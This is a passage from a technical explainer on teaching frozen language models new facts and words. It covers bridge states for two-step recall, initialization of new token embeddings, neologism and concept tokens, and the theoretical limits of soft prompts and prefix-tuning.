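Oddly, a model can combine a newly learned false fact more reliably than its own knowledge. The scoring may partly explain this, since most answers were limited to ten tokens and, as Shi notes, unedited models often reason aloud while trained ones answer tersely. The new entities may also be easier to answer questions about than the originals. In an experiment that addresses both possibilities, Shi retrained Qwen2.5-7B with LEGIBLE on facts it already knew, gave every version the same examples of direct answers, and asked about second facts that the training hadn't covered. Accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.89, while plain fine-tuning on the same sentences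 lowered it to 0.57. The unedited model's own bridges therefore seem imperfect too.

The best evidence for the contract comes from changing only the target. Shi replaced the state for "Portugal" with that word's weight vector from the output matrix, rescaled to the same length. This direction raises the word's score most directly, but accuracy was only 0.22 to 0.23 across the three models, below plain fine-tuning. The word's input embedding gave 0.25 to 0.27. A state recorded while the model was about to repeat a name from the prompt gave 0.67 in Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.5 in the other two. A state can therefore serve both purposes, and the second step depends on whether later layers read it as the entity.

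Shi also reports a correlation of 0.95, over 18 training methods in Qwen2.5-7B, between accuracy and the share of layers in the window at which the bridge is nearer the new entity than the old one. Several of those methods are versions of LEGIBLE with other weights or targets, so they aren't 18 independent tests. AlphaEdit is more informative because it doesn't optimize the bridge. Its bridge was nearer the new entity at 68% of the layers in the window, and its accuracy matched that of a weaker LEGIBLE setting with almost the same share.

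On the type of question that Balesni and colleagues used, which links a fictional person to a real entity, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 0.49 with LEGIBLE and 0.17 with plain fine-tuning. It reached 0.67 when the question named the entity. With LEGIBLE, however, Qwen2.5-7B lost about a third of its correct answers about other subjects of the edited relation, while AlphaEdit preserved nearly all of them. But accuracy with AlphaEdit was only 2% to 12% on two-step questions where only the second fact or both facts had been edited, because those questions never name the subject of the second fact.

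These results come from a single-author preprint whose largest model has 14 billion parameters. At that size, LEGIBLE reached 0.78, compared with 0.38 for plain fine-tuning and 0.61 for the model's own knowledge. Larger models may have less trouble with two-step questions. Redwood Research's *recent llms can do 2 hop and 3 hop* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions about real facts without written reasoning, while GPT-4 answered 9.7%. Those questions rely on facts from pretraining, so the results don't show whether larger models can use facts from fine-tuning.

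### Entities the model has never met

LEGIBLE can copy the model's state for Portugal because the model has already learned facts about Portugal. Shi also tested fictional people and an invented relation, but the bridge was always a familiar entity. For an invented country called Velloria, "This is about Velloria" would still produce a state, but it would mostly reflect the spelling of the name, and later layers could not retrieve a capital from it.

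One possible target is the model's state at the name "Velloria" after a prompt that describes it. Shi's results give some reason to doubt that this would work. When the target was the model's state with the new fact in its prompt, accuracy was 0.25 to 0.32, about the same as for plain fine-tuning, even though the entities were familiar. A single target state would also have to contain everything later tokens need, whereas in an ordinary prompt those tokens can attend to the description itself.

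The model would respond to the state for a similar country, but it would treat Velloria as that country. If the target for Velloria were Portugal's state, for example, the model would give Lisbon as Velloria's capital.

An experimenter could instead adjust the target until the model answers a set of questions about Velloria correctly. The later layers could then use the resulting vector to answer those questions, but not necessarily others. The model might give the right capital and language but an arbitrary currency.

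The remaining option is to teach the model facts about Velloria first and then record its state from the trained model. This would give the later layers something to look up, but ordinary fine-tuning may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues' small models learned the second fact as a separate statement, yet their upper layers couldn't retrieve it from a bridge. The training would probably have to present Velloria as an intermediate state as well as a word. A fair test would then prompt for a fact about Velloria that the model had learned only as a separate statement, and the prompt would describe the country without naming it.

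## Adding a new word: how its embedding is initialized and learned

A language model's tokenizer splits a name like "Velloria" into several tokens because the vocabulary has no single token for it. Developers can add one, and often do when adapting a model to medicine or another language, because shorter token sequences require less computation. The new token's vector enters before the first layer, so every later component can still respond to it and the reading window is not an obstacle. But the layers never received this vector in training, and developers have to choose its few thousand entries.

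### Two vectors for every token

A new token needs an input embedding and an output embedding. The model looks up the input embedding when the token appears in a text, and later layers process it. The output embedding is the token's row in the output matrix, and its dot product with the final stream vector is the token's score. The model needs a good input embedding to respond to the word and a good output embedding to produce it at the right moments. In models with tied embeddings, the input and output matrices are the same, so a single vector serves as both embeddings.

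A bad output embedding can disrupt a model's output before the new word has appeared in any training text or prompt. In Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (2021), John Hewitt added "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" to GPT-2 Small with small random embeddings, the default in a widely used software library. Given the prompt "Dogs are great because they are", the model continued with "Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Aragorn Frodo Aragorn".

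To see why, let s be the new word's score and Z the sum of e^score over all the old words. Adding the word multiplies every old word's probability by Z/(Z + e^s), so the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is

KL = log(1 + e^s/Z).

An embedding close to zero gives the new word a score close to 0, so it adds about e^0 = 1 to the softmax denominator. That is too much when the old scores are all far below 0 rather than around 0. Training leaves them that low in some models, which is possible because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If each of 50,000 old words scored −100, Z would be about e^−89 and the divergence about 89 nats, so the new word would get almost all the probability. GPT-2 Small has this problem on many prompts, but GPT-2 Large doesn't. *Note on adding new elements to the vocabulary* describes the same problem in Gemma.

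Hewitt's remedy is to start at the mean of the n existing output embeddings. A dot product with a mean is the mean of the dot products, so s becomes the average of the old scores. By Jensen's inequality, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, which gives

e^s ≤ Z/n, and therefore KL ≤ log(1 + 1/n).

For n = 50,000, the change is at most 0.00002 nats for any prompt. Adding m words at the mean raises this limit to log(1 + m/n), which is about 0.05 nats for 2,500 words. The new word's probability starts at 1/(n + 1) or less, so the model will hardly ever produce it until training raises its score. This low starting probability doesn't slow training, because when the new word is the right answer, the gradient for its output embedding has the length of the final stream vector times (1 − p), where p is the word's probability. The gradient is therefore largest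 when p is close to zero.

Hewitt also added 100 words to four models and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. Three adapted faster when the new embeddings started at the mean plus a little random noise than when they started as small random vectors. The fourth, GPT-2 Large, adapted equally well from either.

This protects only the output side. The bound holds only until the new word first appears in a text, after which Hewitt expects unpredictable behaviour. If developers also used the exact mean of the old input embeddings as the new input embedding, "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" would enter the network as the same vector, and later layers could not distinguish them. Random noise would make the vectors different without giving either one a meaning. *Token Distillation* (Dobler, Elliott and de Melo, 2025) tested this on medical vocabulary by drawing new embeddings at random from a distribution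 with the mean and spread of the existing ones, then asking eight models to define the new tokens. On average, 0.1% of the definitions were correct, compared with 95.8% when the models received the same words split into existing tokens.

### Tokens that training left out

Trained models already contain tokens whose embeddings have had little or no training. Developers usually build the vocabulary separately from the model, using a smaller collection of text, so some tokens rarely or never occur in the training data. Putting one of these tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", in a prompt can produce garbled or made-up output. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method for finding under-trained tokens from the model's weights.

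Their method relies on a difference in how training changes input and output embeddings. An input embedding gets a gradient only when its token appears in the text. If the token never appears, the vector keeps its small initial value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay. The output embeddings all change at every step, because training lowers the score of every token that doesn't come next. Tokens that never come next receive nearly the same updates, so their output embeddings end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore look for very short input embeddings or, if the model has tied embeddings, for vectors close to the average embedding of some tokens known to be unused.

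They then checked the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with prompts that ask a model to repeat a token. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. By this test, GPT-2 Medium has 49 such tokens, Llama 3 8B has 556 and Gemma 2B has 3,161.

Comparing models that share a vocabulary shows that the training data causes some tokens to be under-trained. GPT-J uses GPT-2's vocabulary but was trained on different text. It has 200 under-trained tokens, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which the same test didn't flag in GPT-2. GPT-NeoX 20B has only 10, probably because its developers built its vocabulary from its training data. OLMo 7B uses the same vocabulary as GPT-NeoX but was trained on different data, and it has 178.

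The repetition test measures whether a model can output a token, so a failure could come from either the token's input vector or its output vector. A marker that occurs only in prompts would also fail, even though later layers may read it well. The length of the input embedding is better evidence of whether later layers can read a token, at least in models with separate input and output matrices. Land and Bartolo counted how often each token occurs in OLMo's training data and found that this length correlated strongly with the counts across the whole range of frequencies.

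### Getting a vector that later layers can read

A model can represent a word that its vocabulary lacks. Dobler and colleagues give the example "palatable", which a model may receive as "pal", "at" and "able". None of the three input embeddings has much to do with taste, but the early layers combine them into a representation of the whole word, which later positions in the text draw on. A single new token has no pieces to combine, so its input embedding must produce the same effect on later positions without this step.

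The usual shortcut is to average the input embeddings of the pieces the word was previously split into. This loses the order of the pieces and everything the early layers would have added. *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) lists another family of methods, including WECHSEL, RAMEN, FOCUS and OFA, which use word vectors from outside the model. These methods typically set the new token's embedding to a weighted average of existing embeddings, with more weight on tokens whose outside vectors are close to the new word's. A French word, for example, could start near English words with similar meanings. This helps when the pieces are uninformative, but like plain averaging, it doesn't take into account the layers that have to read the result. Dobler and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the plain average of the pieces did about as well as these weighted averages.

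A third approach is to train a separate network that predicts embeddings. *CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) starts from a few sentences that contain the new word. It masks the word, runs each sentence through a frozen language model of an older type and an extra trained layer, and averages the results into one vector. Two linear maps then turn this vector into an input embedding and an output embedding for a frozen LLaMA model. During training, the system hides a known word in the same way, and LLaMA predicts another text that contains it. The gradient passes through LLaMA's layers, so the system learns to produce vectors that those layers can use.

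When every training text contained the new token, the predicted embeddings became far longer than ordinary ones. Teehan and colleagues suspect that a long vector was an easy way to make the model predict the token, so they added texts without it. They also added two terms to the training loss that keep LLaMA's internal vectors and word scores close to those it would have had with the original word. On fill-in-the-blank questions in the style of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, the full system scored 35.0% with one example sentence and 44.5% with four. Putting the example sentences in the prompt instead gave 13.9% and 21.8%. The added terms contributed modestly. Without them, the system scored 32.2% and 42.2%, and it did slightly better than the full version when given a definition and two or three sentences.

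### Distilling the old pieces

Token Distillation, the method that Dobler and colleagues propose, uses the model's own response to the old pieces as its target. They first collect up to 25 short passages containing the word, and then

1. run the frozen model on a passage with the word in its old pieces, and record the hidden states at the positions after the word;
2. run it again with the single new token in place of the pieces;
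3. adjust the new input embedding e to reduce the squared distance between the two sets of states.

In symbols, they choose e to minimize the average of

‖H_e(i) − H(j)‖²,

where H(j) is the last layer's state at position j of the original passage, and H_e(i) is the state at the same word in the shortened passage. Only e changes. The method never asks what the right embedding looks like, only that later positions end up in the same state as before. This is the standard that the argument about readers suggests.

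The table gives averages over the eight models for medical multiple-choice questions and for definitions, which another language model judged.

| Source of the new embedding | Medical questions | Correct definitions |
|---|---|---|
| None (old pieces) | 66.5% | 95.8% |
| Random, matched to existing embeddings | 57.5% | 0.1% |
| Average of the old pieces | 60.8% | 18.6% |
| Next-word training on the same passages | 63.0% | 59.4% |
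| Token Distillation | 64.6% | 74.4% |
| Token Distillation with a scaled next-word loss | 64.7% | 83.3% |

The methods differ less clearly on the questions than on the definitions, probably because one can often answer a question without understanding every word. Freezing the old embeddings also matters, because next-word training damaged them when they were left trainable, and accuracy on the questions fell to 59.8%.

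Distillation did better on both tests than ZeTT, a pretrained embedding predictor, for the three models that had one available. The difference was much larger for new tokens that stand for several words, such as "spill the beans". The models correctly defined 15% to 28% of these tokens with ZeTT's vectors and 46% to 86% with distillation.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, most of what the medical questions require from the old pieces seems to reach the later positions within a few layers. Matching the states after layer 4 already gave good results on these questions, and matching the last layer was slightly worse than matching some earlier ones. Dobler and colleagues still use the last layer by default, because an earlier target could miss something that only later layers compute.

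One failure shows why the input and output embeddings need separate treatment. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0% on definitions after distillation. Its input and output embeddings are tied, and nothing in the distillation loss limits a vector's length, so one new token's vector grew so long that the model generated that token constantly. The model still scored 56.2% on the medical questions, above the 54.2% from averaging the pieces' embeddings, so it could apparently still use the new tokens as input even though it could no longer write a sentence. Adding the next-word loss raised its definition score to 79.5%. The other models average 85.0% on definitions with distillation alone.

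In models with separate input and output embedding matrices, distillation doesn't produce an output embedding, since the original model couldn't predict a token outside its vocabulary. Dobler and colleagues suggest omitting the output embedding or, where software requires one, setting it to zero. Hewitt's argument implies that a zero vector is risky in a model whose scores are all far below zero, and that the mean of the old output embeddings would be safer.

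Distillation can only reproduce a response the model already gives. For "Velloria", that response is little more than a guess from the spelling, so a new meaning has to come from other training data.

### Teaching a frozen model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose getting that meaning from examples of the behaviour the word should cause. They add a token, put it in ordinary requests and train only its input embedding. The rest of the model stays frozen, so its output is unchanged whenever the new word is absent. Soft prompts differ in this respect because they usually precede every input.

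Three small experiments tested this on Gemma. In the first, Gemma had never met requests for 400 to 1,000 words, but it did so much more often when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. In the second, a new word made Gemma's guesses more varied when it picked a number from 1 to 9, where it normally chose 5 or 7. The third word was trained on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. With this word in place of "good", answers to requests for an "extremely good" response averaged 3.8 out of 5 in Gemma's own rating, and answers to requests for an "extremely not good" response averaged 3.2. Gemma tends to rate everything 4, so the difference may come mostly from the negated request, which could lead Gemma to refuse.

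In a larger study from October 2025, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught Gemma-3-4B-IT a separate new word for each of seven concepts. For each word, they used 700 questions three times each, adding a sentence such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new token in the blank. A stronger model wrote the "chosen" answers, which showed the concept, while the "rejected" answers showed Gemma's normal behaviour. Each new embedding started as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single". The model could take the new word as input but could not generate it.

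Let c be the amount by which the new embedding has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer compared with the original model, and r the same quantity for the rejected answer. In the form that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write out, the loss is

L = −log σ(β(c − r)) − log σ(βc),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss responds. The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. That could happen while both become less likely, so the second term rewards raising the chosen answer itself.

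Each word's score is the percentage of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers that the word closed on 100 new questions. For single-sentence answers, for example, 0% means an average of 42.9 sentences and 100% means an average of 1.2. The last two columns show the scores when ordinary English supplied by the model itself replaces the new word.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
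|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The words also worked for five narrower concepts, such as mentioning islands, from the steering benchmark AxBench. Answers produced with them scored 1.54 to 1.91 on a scale from 0 to 2. This is close to the 1.72 to 1.92 scored by the training answers, which came from prompts that described the concept explicitly.

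These are strong results for a single vector, but the model can already follow plain English descriptions of most of the concepts. For those, the new word gives access to readers the model already had. The concept "likely" was more demanding. It means answers that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Five examples in the prompt produced such answers 28% of the time, and the trained word 67%. But 63% of these answers were also short, and the trained word for "short" produced likely answers even more often (72%). The model may therefore have learned "likely" partly as "short". Shortness can't be the whole explanation, because when the prompt asked for answers that were both numerical and likely, only 4% were short, and the trained words still satisfied "likely" more often than examples did (24% against 11%).

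As with CoLLEGe, training tended to make the vectors unusually long. A penalty that kept their length near 1 gave somewhat better results when the training prompts used several wordings.

### The model's own descriptions of the word

Hewitt and colleagues also asked Gemma what its new words meant, which they call self-verbalization. Although the training data contained no descriptions, Gemma described the word for wrong answers as marked by "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To test whether such descriptions are right, the researchers put them in the prompt in place of the new word and measured the behaviour again. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves.

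This is good evidence that the descriptions contain useful information, but weaker evidence that Gemma can report what a word means to it. Gemma answered twelve questions, and a second model condensed the answers into one description. Many of the questions included the request that triggers the behaviour, so Gemma's replies could show the behaviour as well as describe it. The second model could have inferred "short" from short replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

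Single synonyms are harder to contaminate in this way, and they closed only 39% of the gap even when the researchers chose the best one. Many resemble the word whose embedding was the starting point. The new word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The one for frequent use of "like" started as "single" and produced "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Training seems to have changed how the model answers a request without fully changing what it lists as synonyms, perhaps because different readers respond to different parts of the same vector. But the word for long answers, which also started as "accurate", produced "extensive" and "lengthy".

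Some synonyms worked although no person would have chosen them. In an early trial with single-sentence answers, Gemma produced "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini-2.5-Flash's median from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such cases machine-only synonyms. An odd request may shorten answers whatever the word is, so a fair comparison would put random nouns in the same sentence. In the main experiment, "text" closed 60% of the gap for single-sentence answers, but "record" closed none of it.

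### One embedding or many weights

The common alternative is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two small trained matrices to some of its weight matrices. Park and colleagues compared the two methods in Mistral 7B Instruct, using the same answers and the same loss. The new word had 4,096 trainable numbers, and LoRA had about 3.4 million.

For answers under 50 words, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap. The model with LoRA wrote longer answers on average than the original model because it sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Its median answer still closed 86.9% of the gap. For answers suited to young children, the new word closed 69.2% of the gap and LoRA closed 60.3%.

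The comparison provides little evidence about what LoRA can do, because Park and colleagues used the same training settings for both methods and didn't tune them for LoRA, a limitation they point out. A plain instruction also did as well as the new word for short answers, at 94.8%, and better for children's answers, at 85.7%. The main advantage of the new word is that users can leave it out.

The two words didn't combine well. With both in the prompt, the score for children's answers fell to 23.4%. Hewitt and colleagues had more success with combinations, especially after training on several prompt wordings, so part of the problem may be that Park and colleagues used only one.

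Park and colleagues also let the model generate the new tokens. When they asked it to describe the word for children's answers, its output sometimes included made-up words such as "poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts at the new word, which had never appeared in a training answer. If so, the model had learned to interpret the word in a prompt but not to generate it.

### Learning a word from its definition

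In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) tried to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a new word from definitions alone, as a person might learn one from a dictionary, without examples of the behaviour it names. They took several definitions of a concept, replaced its name with a new token, and trained only that token's input embedding to predict the text of the definitions.

Their first concept was hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. They put the token in the system prompt, which gives the model its general instructions, and asked the model 1,000 trivia questions. Precision is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

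| Instruction | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Do not generate [new token] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Generate [new token] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with all the definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

The token changes hallucination in the expected direction. But forbidding hallucination only made the model decline more questions, including many it would have answered correctly, and the ordinary word had the same effect. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model can't predict which of its answers will be wrong, in which case no vector for "hallucination" could help it choose which questions to decline. Asking for hallucinations also raised the share of unanswered questions, from 46.2% to 52.3%. The concept should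 have lowered that share, so part of the effect may be general disturbance.

The second concept, recasting, worked better. In language teaching, a teacher recasts a pupil's sentence by repeating it in correct form without pointing out the mistake. When pupils' sentences contained errors, the model recast 62.3% of them with the new token in its instructions, compared with 16.7% with the word "recasting" and 23.3% with no instruction to correct anything. The model could evidently recast sentences, but the English name mostly led it to correct mistakes openly. Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised the rate to 94.0%, but the model then also "corrected" 90.1% of the sentences that had no errors and asked the required follow-up question only 63.1% of the time. With the token, it still "corrected" 53.8% of the error-free sentences, but it asked the question 98.0% of the time.

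The last experiment is directly relevant to the problem of an invented country. Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo, then tested each with ten prompts. With the Eiffel Tower token, the model named the builder, wrote accurate summaries and completed analogies. With the Austral Tower token, it wrote fluently about a famous tower in Uruguay, but frequently made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. When a prompt led up to the tower's location, Montevideo and Buenos Aires were both likely next words.

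Ten prompts are a small test, and the training text for the fictional tower also spelled out its name after each token, which may have made the theme easier to learn. Earlier work had trained a single input vector to make a frozen model recite a long text word for word, so lack of space in the vector is probably not the cause. But that vector had to reproduce only one text, while the fictional tower's vector had to fit many passages that mention the tower in different contexts. The Eiffel Tower token needed only to activate facts that the model's weights already contained. A frozen model taught "Velloria" from an encyclopedia article would therefore probably write about Velloria as a country but make up the capital.

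## Soft prompts: what trained input vectors can and cannot make a frozen model do

One trained vector wasn't enough to teach a frozen model the facts about an invented tower, so an obvious next step is to train more of them. A soft prompt is a sequence of trained vectors, from a handful to a few hundred, placed before every input to adapt a model to a task without changing its weights. Training a soft prompt adjusts far more numbers than training a single new token, but the model can still use the vectors only through its frozen layers.

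### Training a soft prompt or a prefix

The vectors s₁, …, sₙ of a soft prompt take the place of token embeddings and can have any values. The experimenter collects inputs x with the desired responses y, runs the model on the vectors followed by x, and measures the log-probability of y. The gradient passes back through the frozen layers and changes only the vectors, so training looks for the s₁, …, sₙ that maximize

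log P(y | s₁, …, sₙ, x), summed over the examples.

Prefix-tuning (Li and Liang, *Prefix-Tuning*, 2021) does this at every layer, replacing the states that the model would have computed at the first n positions with trained vectors specific to that layer. A prefix can imitate any soft prompt, because the experimenter can set the deeper vectors to whatever the model would have computed from that prompt, but most prefixes have no equivalent soft prompt. Li and Liang found that performance dropped significantly when they trained only the input vectors. Longer prefixes improved performance up to about 10 vectors for describing tables in words and 200 for summarizing.

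How the vectors are generated also matters. An attention head turns each prefix vector into a key, which attracts attention, and a value, which supplies content. *Revisiting Prefix-tuning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual training method works well because it ties the keys and values together, which reduces the number of examples needed to learn them.

### The limit in one attention layer

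Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive a limit on what a prefix can do within a single attention layer. Suppose that a position attends to p positions of ordinary text, the content. The head computes a score for each, and the exponentials of these scores are e₁, …, eₚ. The attention on position j is then

Aⱼ = eⱼ / (e₁ + … + eₚ).

A prefix vector s adds one more exponential, e₀, to the denominator. The prefix takes a share a = e₀ / (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₚ) of the attention, and the attention on position j becomes

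A′ⱼ = eⱼ / (e₀ + e₁ + … + eₚ) = (1 − a)Aⱼ.

A prefix reduces the attention on every content position by the same proportion, so the ratios between them stay fixed. If two words have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the prefix takes half the attention, the weights become 0.4 and 0.1. The first word still gets four times as much attention as the second, whatever prefix is used. Fine-tuning can reverse which word gets more attention, because it changes the matrices that produce the attention scores.

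The head's output changes in an equally simple way. If t is the output without the prefix, the new output is

t′ = aW_V s + (1 − a)t.

The text affects only the share a, not the vector W_V s. A prefix therefore acts much like an ordinary steering vector, except that its strength varies with the text and the original output shrinks as that strength grows. Petrov and colleagues found that both formulas held for an attention head in the first layer of LLaMA.

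In each head, n prefix vectors add a weighted sum of n fixed vectors, which can vary in up to n dimensions. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) points out that a head's output has few dimensions, so a prefix of moderate length could in principle shift it in any direction. Trained prefixes seem to use little of this freedom. In a ten-vector prefix that Petrov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 to classify emotions, each vector's share of the first layer's attention barely changed with the text, so the layer in effect received one constant vector. The shares varied more in some later layers.

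The same limit applies at every layer to a soft prompt placed before the text. Each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the states at the prompt's positions never depend on the text that follows. This argument doesn't cover a soft prompt placed after the text, because its deeper states do depend on the text.

### Why deeper layers loosen the limit

The derivation compares attention with and without the prefix for the same inputs to a layer. From the second layer on, the inputs are no longer the same. Write μ for W_V s, so that the first layer's output at position i is t′ᵢ = aᵢμ + (1 − aᵢ)tᵢ. Leaving out MLPs, normalization and the residual stream's running sum, as Petrov and colleagues do, the second layer's score between positions i and j comes from a fixed matrix H:

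t′ᵢ·Ht′ⱼ = aᵢaⱼ μ·Hμ + (1 − aᵢ)aⱼ tᵢ·Hμ + aᵢ(1 − aⱼ) μ·Htⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ) tᵢ·Htⱼ.

The third term depends on the content at position j, and it was absent before. Through this term, a prefix in the first layer could, for example, make the second layer attend more to every verb, which could well swap weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Only the last term compares the content of two positions, and the prefix can only scale it. If H doesn't already match words that rhyme, no prefix can make the head in this simplified network attend to words because they rhyme with the current word. The MLPs in a real network make the prefix's effects more varied, and Petrov and colleagues don't derive a comparable limit for that case.

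### Which tasks a prefix can bring out

Petrov and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers they trained from scratch to process short lists of numbers. The last column gives the accuracy of a method that changes weights, where they included one for comparison.

| What the model had learned | New task | Accuracy with a prefix | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting in ascending order | Sorting in descending order | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
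| Sorting either way, adding 1 or adding 2, at random | Any one of these four | 90–98% | |
| The same four tasks | Sorting in ascending order, then adding 1 | 93% | |
| The same four tasks | Replacing each number with how often it occurs | 0–1% | 92% (LoRA) |

The model in the first row had one layer and one head, which attended to the smallest numbers first. Full fine-tuning reversed this pattern, but a prefix could not. The second model's input didn't specify which of four tasks to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time until a single prefix vector specified the task. Petrov and colleagues suggest that its attention layer works on all four tasks in parallel and that the prefix's constant vector causes the MLP to select one. They conclude that prefixes can bring out and combine skills from pretraining, but may be unable to teach a task that requires a new skill.

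The counting result fits Petrov and colleagues' account of attention less well than the sorting result does. The model learned to count with a LoRA that had the same number of trained parameters as the prefix. They applied the LoRA only to the MLPs, so the attention matrices stayed frozen, as they do with a prefix, and changing them can't have been necessary for counting. The LoRA did change how the MLPs process their inputs, which a prefix can't do.

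Some failures may also come from training rather than from a limit on prefixes. In the appendix, a 32-layer model with a 50-vector prefix failed to recover three of the four tasks it had already learned, although shorter and longer prefixes succeeded. Prefixes of 100 vectors reached about 50% on the task of replacing rare numbers with zero, which also seems to need counting. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that combining old skills may not fully explain which tasks a prefix can make the model do.

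### Attention in larger models

Prefix-tuning often does badly on recent language models. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA2-7B-Chat on one example per category. Prefix-tuning reached 5.6% on a 28-way emotion task and 61.3% on sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, while LoRA reached 36.2% and 90.1%. Yet when Wang and colleagues excluded attention on the prefix and rescaled the rest, the last layer's attention pattern over the real tokens looked clearly different from the original model's. They conclude that prefix-tuning's poor performance isn't due to an inability to change attention patterns.

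The two-layer formula predicts this change in attention, so the change is consistent with Petrov and colleagues' derivation. It does rule out the simplest explanation, that attention in a deep model stays as it was. But a prefix that changes attention may still be unable to change it in the way a task requires, and the experiment doesn't test this. The evidence is also limited, because the attention maps cover only one text from each of two datasets. A broader comparison, in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, measured the states at layer 18 rather than attention. It found that a 32-vector prefix changed those states much more than LoRA did (a similarity to the original of 0.82 against 0.998).

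Wang and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in the share a. When a is large, the term (1 − a)t is small and the model loses information about the input, but when a is small, the prefix has little effect. A long input makes a smaller because every content token adds to the denominator. If the prefix's exponentials sum to 10 and each content token's is 1, the prefix gets half the attention over 10 content tokens but about 1% over 1,000.

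To avoid the trade-off, they replaced the prefix with a trained matrix whose output is added to the head's output outside the attention weights. Accuracy rose to 45.2% and 92.7%. This supports their explanation, but the improvement could instead come from the matrix being able to add a wider range of vectors than a prefix can. Their training settings may also have disadvantaged prefixes, because the reported learning rate of 0.00002 is common for changing weights but may be too low for vectors trained from scratch on so few examples.

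### Universality results

Other theorems seem to say the opposite, that a prompt can make a transformer do anything. A small construction by Petrov and colleagues shows how this is possible. Take a vocabulary of V tokens and any rule m that assigns a response to each token. The whole rule fits into one input vector,

s = (m(1)/V, m(2)/V, …, m(V)/V),

and they design a transformer that looks up the right entry. With three tokens and the rule 1→3, 2→1, 3→2, the vector is (1, ⅓, ⅔). When the user enters token 2, the attention layer adds (0, 1, 0), which gives (1, 4/3, ⅔). The next layer subtracts 1 from each entry and sets negative results to zero, leaving (0, ⅓, 0), and the last layers turn ⅓ into token 1.

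There are V^V such rules, 27 in this example, and the right vector can select any of them, while an ordinary token in the same place could select at most three. The attention pattern doesn't have to change, because the vector already contains the answer to every possible input. In a follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), Petrov and colleagues extend this idea and prove that a transformer with certain weights can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function, given the right prefix.

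These theorems are about weights chosen for the purpose. The three-token transformer can use any rule because its layers were built to decode that format. A developer with a frozen language model has to use the weights that training produced, and with some weights a prompt can do very little. Petrov and colleagues give the extreme case of an MLP that destroys all the information passing through it, so no prefix can have any effect. The universality results therefore don't conflict with the failures on small models, and they don't predict what a prompt can do in a particular pretrained model.

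### Prompting a model of coin flips

The limits are easier to study when the best possible behaviour is known exactly. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, arranged this with coin flips. They trained two networks, a transformer with one attention layer and an LSTM (an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time), on sequences of 100 flips. Each sequence came from a new coin, whose bias, the probability of heads, could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. The best predictor for such data starts with no preference between biases and updates with each flip. After k heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of

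(k + 1)/(n + 2).

They then froze the networks and looked for a prompt that would adapt them to a single coin of bias 0.2. The best predictor for this coin always gives 0.2, regardless of the earlier flips. A soft prompt of six vectors achieved this in both networks. The predictions stayed optimal for 50 flips, the length of the tuning sequences, and were only slightly worse at 200.

Genewein and colleagues tried all 64 sequences of six flips as ordinary prompts, and none did as well as the soft prompt. This is probably because six flips can't produce an estimate of 0.2. Under the formula, one head in six gives 2/8, or 0.25, and six tails give 0.125. After so few flips, the model would also keep changing its estimate as it saw real ones. In theory, a long sequence with heads on a fifth of its flips would work too, because it would make the model nearly certain of the bias. The soft prompt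 apparently produced that certainty in six steps. It needed the full 128-dimensional embedding space, since prefixes that used any two numbers in place of each heads or tails token did not do as well.

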